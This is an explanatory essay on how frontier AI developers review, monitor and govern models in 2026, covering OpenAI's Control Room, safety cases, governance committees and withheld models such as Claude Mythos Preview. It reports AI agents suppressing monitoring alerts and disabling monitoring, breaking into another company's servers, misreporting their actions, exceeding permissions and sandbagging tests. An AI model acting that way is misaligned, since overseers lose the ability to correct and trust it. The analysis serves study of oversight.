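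OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the concern looks like a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they must pause the work. Under these rules, a model could keep running for up to an hour, which is a long time for an agent that can hack. The 35-second stop that OpenAI announced in November seems a small part of that delay. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitoring model can now trigger the stop itself, which would shorten the delay considerably.

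Constantin dates most of the Preparedness Framework to December 2023. As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published its promised rewrite, although it has described many of the new practices in separate posts. OpenAI (2026) presents the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as an explanation of how the company's practices fit the law in California and the European Union, and says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation.

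### Evidence at each of the three stages

OpenAI's November account describes four kinds of protection: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. The most important protection changes from stage to stage, so the safety reviews between stages need different evidence.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on a sandbox to contain the model. Its barriers include virtual machines, restricted permissions and boundaries in the company's network and cloud systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The evidence needed at this stage is mostly about the environment, such as whether the barriers hold under attack.

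The Insider reports that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety justification. The software running the model must get permission from the Control Room before each answer, and permission is denied if staff have stopped the job. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier research models can't produce any output. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

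Before internal deployment, the evidence has to be more about the model itself, because the sandbox will no longer contain most of what the model might do. IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more at this stage on alignment, restrictions built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring. It looks particularly for attempts to bypass security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information somewhere unauthorised.

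External deployment exposes the model to misuse by outsiders and to many more situations in which it might misbehave. For Astra, OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use that involves tools, matching its internal system. It described alignment as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

A model can fail the last review because of how it behaves, even if it has no new dangerous ability. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. The framework's capability thresholds don't cover either problem.

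### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's September guidelines would have developers gather structured evidence during the research stage. OpenAI wants them to review training data and scoring programs, both automatically and by hand, to make sure these don't reward cheating. It also wants them to measure alignment throughout the training run, including under worst-case conditions, and track whether the model recognises when it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the run should be blocked if this recognition exceeds set limits.

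The programs that score a model during training shouldn't see its written reasoning. If they did, training might reward reasoning that looks good, and the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing the same harmful things. The reasoning would then be of little use for monitoring the model.

OpenAI proposes testing containment by having versions of the model from partway through its training attack the sandbox. These attacks should cover every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. Records of what agents do should go into storage that nobody can edit, so that a model can't change them to hide what it did and staff can't change them by accident.

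The operating rules are meant to make it possible to stop a run. Several senior managers should review the case, each with a veto, and colleagues should describe in advance how the run might go wrong. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where else they have used a misaligned model, for example to write training data or score another model's answers, so that they can remove its influence. This addresses the worry that a misaligned model could pass its problems on to a successor, provided someone has noticed the misalignment.

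After a misalignment incident, the developer should find the root cause, ask why it wasn't detected sooner and disclose the findings publicly.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, and exclude both internal and external deployment, which are an important part of the decision. A safety case for one of these stages can't simply be reused for another. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to "a given context". Evidence that a model can't escape a sandbox is useful for a training run, but it is little help in predicting what the same model will do with access to the company's code. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already pointed out that safety cases could inform decisions about internal deployment, so OpenAI could extend the method.

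Full safety cases are harder to make for frontier models than for aircraft, which helps explain why OpenAI calls them an aspiration. Aircraft engineers know a good deal about how parts fail, and can use this to argue that the whole aircraft is safe. With a new frontier model, part of the evidence that a training run is safe only exists once the run has started. In August, OpenAI relied on smaller runs before going ahead with its largest one. This is a sensible approach, but the smaller runs help only as far as they predict the large run.

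Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reviewed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thinks following all of them would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of listing risks and answering each in turn, which presumably leaves the company exposed to risks that aren't on the list. He would also count an attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it. I think he is right to count such attempts as evidence, since a developer can learn almost as much about the model from a blocked attempt as from a successful one.

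### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has moved away from fixed safeguards at each threshold. Its February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The policy still names dangerous capabilities, including help with both known and new chemical or biological weapons, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is roughly the ability to fit two years of past progress into one. That is much lower than OpenAI's Critical threshold of a fivefold speed-up, although the two companies attach different consequences to crossing these thresholds.

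The main evidence under the new policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months. It describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which protections are in place, and gives an overall judgement of the risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly explain how that model changes the analysis.

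A periodic report suits internal-only models better than a test tied to a launch, because the report can cover a model that never becomes a product. But a strong model could be in internal use for weeks before the next report appears.

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use an early version widely, according to the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. It was the first time the company had done this, and it wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. A day is enough to catch frequent or obvious misbehaviour, but it is probably too short to catch the kind of failure OpenAI found in its long-running model, because that failure appeared only in real use.

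The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels. These cover misuse (including cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation), AI research, and the kind of reasoning a model would need to undermine human control. The company runs tests designed to warn it before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before external launch. In 2025, it extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced AI research capabilities.

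Of the three written policies, Google DeepMind's comes closest to requiring a full safety case for an internal-only model that does AI research. The policy's term "large-scale" is open to interpretation, and a small team could do a lot with such a model before anyone considered its use large-scale.

| Policy or practice | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Security controls at High, plus misalignment safeguards before large-scale use if the model is High in cybersecurity. At Critical, adequate safeguards during development | A Capabilities Report and, at High or above, a Safeguards Report showing that the risk is sufficiently low |
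| OpenAI, November 2026 account | A safety review, with emphasis on alignment tests and live monitoring | A further review, covering misuse and misalignment at scale |
| Anthropic, policy since February 2026 | Periodic Risk Reports, and for Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wide use | A published account of how a significantly more capable model changes the risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | A safety case before large-scale use, for models with advanced AI research capabilities | A safety case for any model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level |

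### Models that recognise tests

All of these reviews depend on a model behaving in tests roughly as it will in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes its alignment look stronger than it is, or it may hide an ability (called sandbagging), which makes it look less dangerous. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, its 2025 framework calls for a test method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

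OpenAI's system card for Astra lists awareness of tests as one limit on what its alignment results show. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* research page lists a study of the gap between agents' behaviour in safety tests and in actual use, and another of models' reasoning about how a task will be monitored or rewarded. The second study found several overlapping processes behind this reasoning and no single mechanism, so developers may be unable to remove it by switching off one signal in the model.

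A model's guesses about how it is being tested can make it behave worse as well as better. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents' mistaken belief about how they would be scored made them more dangerous.

Rare failures would be a problem even if models never noticed tests. Suppose a model completes *n* independent test runs without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is given by

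$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If staff then gave the model a million tasks, they could see about 1,000 failures. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks would take about three million failure-free runs on tasks similar to real work. This is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after its review and to be careful about how quickly internal use grows.

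### Reasoning that monitors can't read

Developers have partly compensated for weak tests by reading models' reasoning. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI disclosed that monitors are substantially less able to oversee Astra through its written reasoning than they were with GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to the news site Forkast, chain-of-thought controllability, which measures how well a model can shape its written reasoning when asked to, rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. The increase probably makes oversight harder, though Forkast presents it as an improvement, because a model with more control over its reasoning may be able to leave out an incriminating step. The figure is not evidence that Astra does this unprompted. Forkast attributes the less readable reasoning to a design in which the model does more of its thinking without writing it down.

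OpenAI replied that the worrying results came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. It also said that it had found no evidence that Astra hides messages in unrelated text, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI agreed that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend only on reading the model's reasoning.

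I find this reply only partly reassuring. Tests that push a model to evade monitoring are the right way to find out whether it could. The lower rate of violations is good evidence about ordinary behaviour, but it comes from a model that is harder to monitor, and the tests of that model have the limits described above. The activation classifiers OpenAI now uses may help, because they look at internal activity and don't need the model to write anything down. It is less clear how well they would detect kinds of misbehaviour they weren't trained on.

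Google DeepMind's framework similarly relies on automated monitoring of a model's reasoning as an early defence against deceptive models. The company acknowledges that it will need another defence once models can reason effectively in ways that people can't monitor.

### Saturated tests and dangers that nobody can rule out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. This matters more for safety than for ordinary comparisons, because a low score on an easy test is the easiest evidence to get that a model is safe. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing a pathogen, nobody needs to run an expensive trial.

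A perfect score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Finding out may require a laboratory study lasting months, by which time the company may have a newer model.

Companies then report that they can't rule out a danger. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It could no longer show that the model was below the relevant threshold, though it hadn't established that the model had crossed it.

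OpenAI faced the same problem with Astra, at a higher level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that the model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Without waiting for confirmation, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules, and monitored all use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Eleven days later, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold until staff moved them to more secure systems. Staff moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in its *Safety overview* (2026) of 3 September.

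Both companies have treated an unresolved danger as a reason for more protection, which seems clearly right. This also removes some of the incentive to leave a test unfinished, because an unclear result no longer lets the company carry on as before. But someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to require more protection. A company under pressure could set that threshold high, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

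OpenAI has since proposed a measure of general capability that is harder to saturate. As InfoCom reports, it wants to base common thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at each of $N$ points, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

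A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower number is better. Perplexity can keep improving long after a model has answered every question on a fixed exam. It could also give an early warning, because a developer can calculate it during pre-training, before the model has learned to act as an agent.

But perplexity doesn't measure danger or alignment. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. OpenAI has published the trend for its own models, but the figures come from the company's internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

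## Who decides inside the companies

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the people who decide whether to use or release a model also run the business. Staff advisers usually review the evidence first, and at some companies an outside director or trustee can step in later. The companies differ mainly in who picks these reviewers and what the reviewers can do if they disagree.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

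OpenAI (2023) set up the Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group as a team of safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group makes recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates. Leadership makes the company's final decision on whether a model goes ahead and how much remaining risk to accept.

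Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the role is supposed to rotate. OpenAI reasonably wants some members to stay on for continuity and others to bring a fresh view. But leadership could also remove a persistent objector within a year by not reappointing them. The framework doesn't list the members.

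OpenAI also states that the group can't "filibuster", because leadership can make decisions without its participation. This prevents the group from blocking a model by never reaching a conclusion. A deadline for the group's advice would also prevent this, while still requiring leadership to hear the advice. Under the current rule, the chief executive could approve a model before the group had looked at it, though nothing published shows that Altman has done this.

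The group has more power over what happens before a decision. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it can call for deeper tests or bring in independent experts. It also settles unclear cases about which models the framework covers, a power that matters most for internal-only models. If the group decides that an agent used only by staff isn't enough of an advance to be covered, nobody has to write the reports that would bring it to leadership's attention.

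OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they could find out if leadership had rejected the group's advice. The public probably couldn't, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but not the group's recommendation.

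Leadership also decides whether to change the Preparedness Framework, after the advisory group reviews the proposed changes and makes a recommendation, as it does for a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, has a somewhat more open process. The advisory group, several senior managers or executive leadership can propose updates, and the legal department manages them. OpenAI presents material changes to the Foundation board's safety committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for approval, and publishes the changes within 30 days.

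### The Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board.

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In late 2025 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive and lawyer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026.

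Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and require reports and information. But OpenAI gives the full board, which includes Altman, the power to reverse those decisions. Going by that text alone, the committee would have to persuade the other directors before it could block a decision.

The committee gained a stronger power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring, because they supervise charities and OpenAI had begun as one. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California attorney general's office investigated the original plan and its replacement for about a year and a half. It obtained concessions on using charitable assets for their intended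 purpose, prioritizing safety, and keeping OpenAI in California.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out terms that bear more directly on release decisions:

- The Foundation appoints the directors of the commercial company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
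- The committee's chair may not be a director of the commercial company, but can attend its board meetings and receive its safety information.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

So the committee can stop a release without showing that the model has crossed a capability threshold. This is useful because the thresholds miss some serious problems, such as the dishonesty OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

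The committee's power to stop internal use is less clear. Delaware's terms mention halting a release, but they also give the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops its models, and its power to require safeguards isn't obviously limited to models for sale. The committee could argue that these powers let it restrict staff access or freeze a model's use. It might be safer to ask the full board to reverse leadership's decision, since nothing in the framework limits the board's reversal power to releases.

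Both routes work only if there is a decision to review. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight. The advisory group's recommendations do inform both the written justification that a model's risks are acceptable and the approval for further development and internal use. But unlike a release, which has a date and which people outside the company notice, internal use can start with a few researchers and spread, so the committee may hear of it only after staff have come to depend on the model.

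The committee's independence is also limited. In late 2025, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the commercial company, so most of the committee's members were overseeing a business they also helped to run. The rule about considering only the mission should reduce this conflict. Christiano has an arrangement like Kolter's. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

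Christiano was also unusually blunt for a new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he doesn't think the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He presents these as rough personal beliefs, but they imply that he expects the annual risk to rise. A constant 4% a year would total about 11.5% over three years, so reaching 15% requires roughly 6% in each of the last two.

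Christiano's appointment gives the committee another member who can question the technical evidence himself, though OpenAI may not follow his advice. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the company to proceed. The officer approves training and deployment decisions, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024.

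A second signature is a check if the officer is willing to withhold it. But Kaplan co-founded the company and presumably has a large stake in its success, so he is less independent than an outside director could be.

Before going ahead with a model, the two had to send their decision and the supporting reports to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need permission from either. Changing the policy itself required the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust. Even with this requirement, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply in May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The board presumably also approved the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the pledge to pause.

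The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and that number rises over time to a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

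The Trust has only indirect power over a particular model. It can't order Anthropic to withhold one, but it can elect different directors, and a majority of the board could then replace the chief executive or tell him to withhold the model. This threat is serious enough to give Amodei good reason to care what the trustees think. But replacing directors is far too slow for a model that staff plan to start using next week, and it is a drastic response to a disagreement about one release.

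Shareholders can also take away the Trust's power. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but didn't say how large. Anthropic describes this provision as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement.

A stock market listing makes this provision more important, even if the Trust's formal powers stay the same. Some early investors put money into Anthropic knowing that the Trust might one day favour safety over profit. Investors who buy shares on an exchange may be less patient, and they could eventually hold enough votes to influence the outcome. But widely scattered shareholders are harder to organise into a supermajority, which would protect the Trust. A listing would also give outsiders more information, because a public company must describe its voting rights and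 board arrangements in public filings.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. In 2025, its co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of very capable systems and recommends safety measures. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who worked on responsibility, co-chaired it.

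Under the 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan when a model's test results suggest it is close to a dangerous capability level. The plan then goes to bodies such as these two councils or Google's own Trust and Compliance Council for review and approval. This gives them a stronger role than OpenAI's advisory group has. But the framework doesn't specify which council must approve the plan, and all of the councils are made up of company insiders.

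No outside trust or nonprofit oversees Google DeepMind. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the final authority, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes.

Under Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team reviews a model's risk assessment and can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. If a model reaches the highest risk level, Meta is supposed to stop development and limit access to a small number of experts, so the framework also covers internal use. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and could replace any directors who tried to overrule him.

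xAI, now part of SpaceX, published a risk framework in August 2025 under which it assigns each major risk to an "owner" on its staff. This makes someone responsible for watching the risk, but it doesn't give that person a clear right to stop a model. Elon Musk controls the company.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints them | Is internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
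| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Safety and Security Committee for releases, Foundation board for any decision | Leadership appoints the advisers, and the Foundation's board its own members | Yes, for agents that substantially raise capability. The committee's power to halt is explicit only for releases |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, with the Trust able to change its membership | The Trust elects some directors, rising to a majority. Trustees choose their successors | Partly, now mainly through periodic Risk Reports |
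| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Safety and research teams | Internal councils approve response plans | Google and Alphabet leadership | The company | Yes, for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research capabilities |
| Meta (2025 framework) | Teams that assess the risk | A leadership team | Zuckerberg, through his votes | The company | Yes, at the highest risk level |
| xAI (2025 framework) | Staff who "own" each risk | Company leadership | Musk | The company | No separate procedure described |

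### Has a committee ever stopped a launch?

Critics of these arrangements say that no published record shows a safety committee stopping a launch against the wishes of a company's leaders, and this appears to be true. The closest case is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the cancellation, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes an explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Neither account suggests a disagreement between leadership and a committee. The Safety Advisory Group may well have recommended the cancellation, but OpenAI presented it as the company's own decision.

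OpenAI likewise announced its July pause in internal use of its long-running model and its August and September training freezes as company decisions. There is no public case of a veto by Anthropic's Trust or Google DeepMind's councils either.

The absence of a recorded veto is weaker evidence that the committee lacks power than critics sometimes suggest. In November 2025, Kolter said his committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it met certain safety conditions, but he declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. If the committee gets what it wants in a private meeting, no veto will appear in the record. Leaders may also avoid proposing a launch that they expect the committee to reject. The public record would therefore look much the same whether the committee was powerful and respected or approved everything.

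The best-known clash between an AI company's directors and its chief executive was about trust rather than a particular model. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A committee that wanted to halt a valuable model today would have clearer authority over a narrower question, which should help, but it could face similar pressure from staff and investors.

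### What the overseers know

A committee also has to know about a release before it can stop it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. OpenAI has since given its committee a right to reports and information, so this is unlikely to happen again with a major release, though the committee still depends on staff to tell it which facts matter.

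Sometimes the staff don't know either. OpenAI's leaders missed warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and a committee that read every document those leaders received would probably have missed them too. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If a model can interfere with the evidence, even honest reports to a committee may be wrong.

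Directors can deal with part of this by asking for raw records, questioning researchers without their managers present, or hiring their own experts. They may not have the time, because outside directors usually have other jobs, but they have some legal reason to try. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the break-in, names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the commercial company.

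### The case for leaving the decision with the company

Deciding whether a model is safe requires a lot of technical knowledge, much of it recent and confidential. The people who trained a model know which test results to distrust and which safeguards have failed before. Outsiders would need weeks to learn this, and by then OpenAI might have a newer model. The staff's advantage is even greater in an emergency, because no board committee could meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to assess a serious alert.

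Another argument for giving the chief executive the final decision is responsibility. Someone has to move engineers and computing power from products to safeguards, and the Preparedness Framework makes leadership responsible for providing those resources. A committee that could only say no wouldn't face the consequences of refusing too often, and might not be able to fix the problem it had found. It is also easier to hold one person to account for a bad release than a group that reached a compromise.

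The companies can also point to what they have done. The day before its annual developers' conference, an awkward time to lose a product, OpenAI announced that it was dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for this but calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such decisions, because each has a strong financial reason to offer the best model on the market. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

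One good decision by willing leaders is weak evidence of how unwilling leaders would act. The example also concerns a release, where the standard is higher. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants development to be safe wherever a model is used, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for shipping to users. This suggests that staff may use a model that OpenAI considers unfit for customers. That can be sensible, but it also means that OpenAI applies a lower standard to internal use, where outside checks are weaker.

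The argument from technical knowledge is much stronger for stopping a model than for starting or restarting one. Speed matters when an agent is breaking into another company's servers, but rarely when OpenAI is deciding whether to give thousands of employees access to a new model or end a freeze on training. A company could let any of several people stop a model and require all of them to agree before it runs again. The manager vetoes in OpenAI's September guidelines are a step toward this for training runs. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, the chief executive can go ahead with deployment without the advisory group.

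## Models that were held back in 2026

Public records document three decisions from 2026 in some detail. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its work on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies also froze the use or training of other models during the year.

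### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. Over the following weeks, they found it was much better at hacking than the company's earlier models.

To attack a program, a model has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in the code) and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to do damage. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, was good at finding flaws but almost always failed to exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

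In a second test, each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the damage from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6's highest result was level 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate targets, all fully patched. Ten in 7,000 is a low success rate, but attempts are cheap. A thousand runs against OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

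This ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from specific training. Anthropic therefore probably couldn't have built a model that was as good at programming without it. The model also reduced the skill an attacker would need. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build whole attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

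Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, so Anthropic couldn't describe them without helping attackers. For some flaws, it published hashes, which are strings of characters computed from a document, so that it can later prove it had the document in April. Anthropic also paid security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. This is decent evidence, though a company can also benefit from a reputation for building models too powerful to sell.

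### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it didn't plan to make it generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a restricted access programme instead, in which organisations responsible for important software would use the model to find and fix flaws in that software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

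The idea was to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more from such models in the long run, because they can fix bugs before new code ships. They think attackers could benefit more in the short run if developers release the models carelessly.

Anthropic states in the system card that its safety framework didn't require it to withhold the model. It also concludes that catastrophic risks remain low, based on an assessment that covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

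In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's model the first since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld entirely from the public. He thinks OpenAI's caution in 2019 was reasonable but general, since nobody knew what large amounts of machine-written text would do. Anthropic was concerned about a specific danger and had thousands of newly discovered flaws as evidence.

Anthropic may still have been late in telling the public about the risks, as a critic argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It did so on 7 April, but by its own account many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Whether it was late depends on whether restricted access counts as a public deployment. The best defence the critic can think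 of is that only access for the 40 or so additional organisations counted, if they got it on 7 April, but the critic finds that distinction unprincipled. The objection seems fair, because if early partners don't count, a developer could share a dangerous model with a dozen large companies and publish nothing about it.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced access for about 150 organisations beyond the original 50 or so. The new group covered more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. Deciding who got access gave Anthropic a lot of influence over the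 security industry, because a security company with the model could find flaws that its competitors couldn't.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate problems in their own software, so their findings are better evidence for Anthropic's original claims than its internal tests are. Anthropic now considered the bottleneck to be checking, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than finding them, and it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The value of the head start depends on how much defenders can fix in that time.

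### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a newer and slightly stronger model in two forms that share the same weights. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and was available only to vetted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Biology also needed safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed its threshold for helping to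 create novel weapons, but it was less sure of this than with earlier models, and it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

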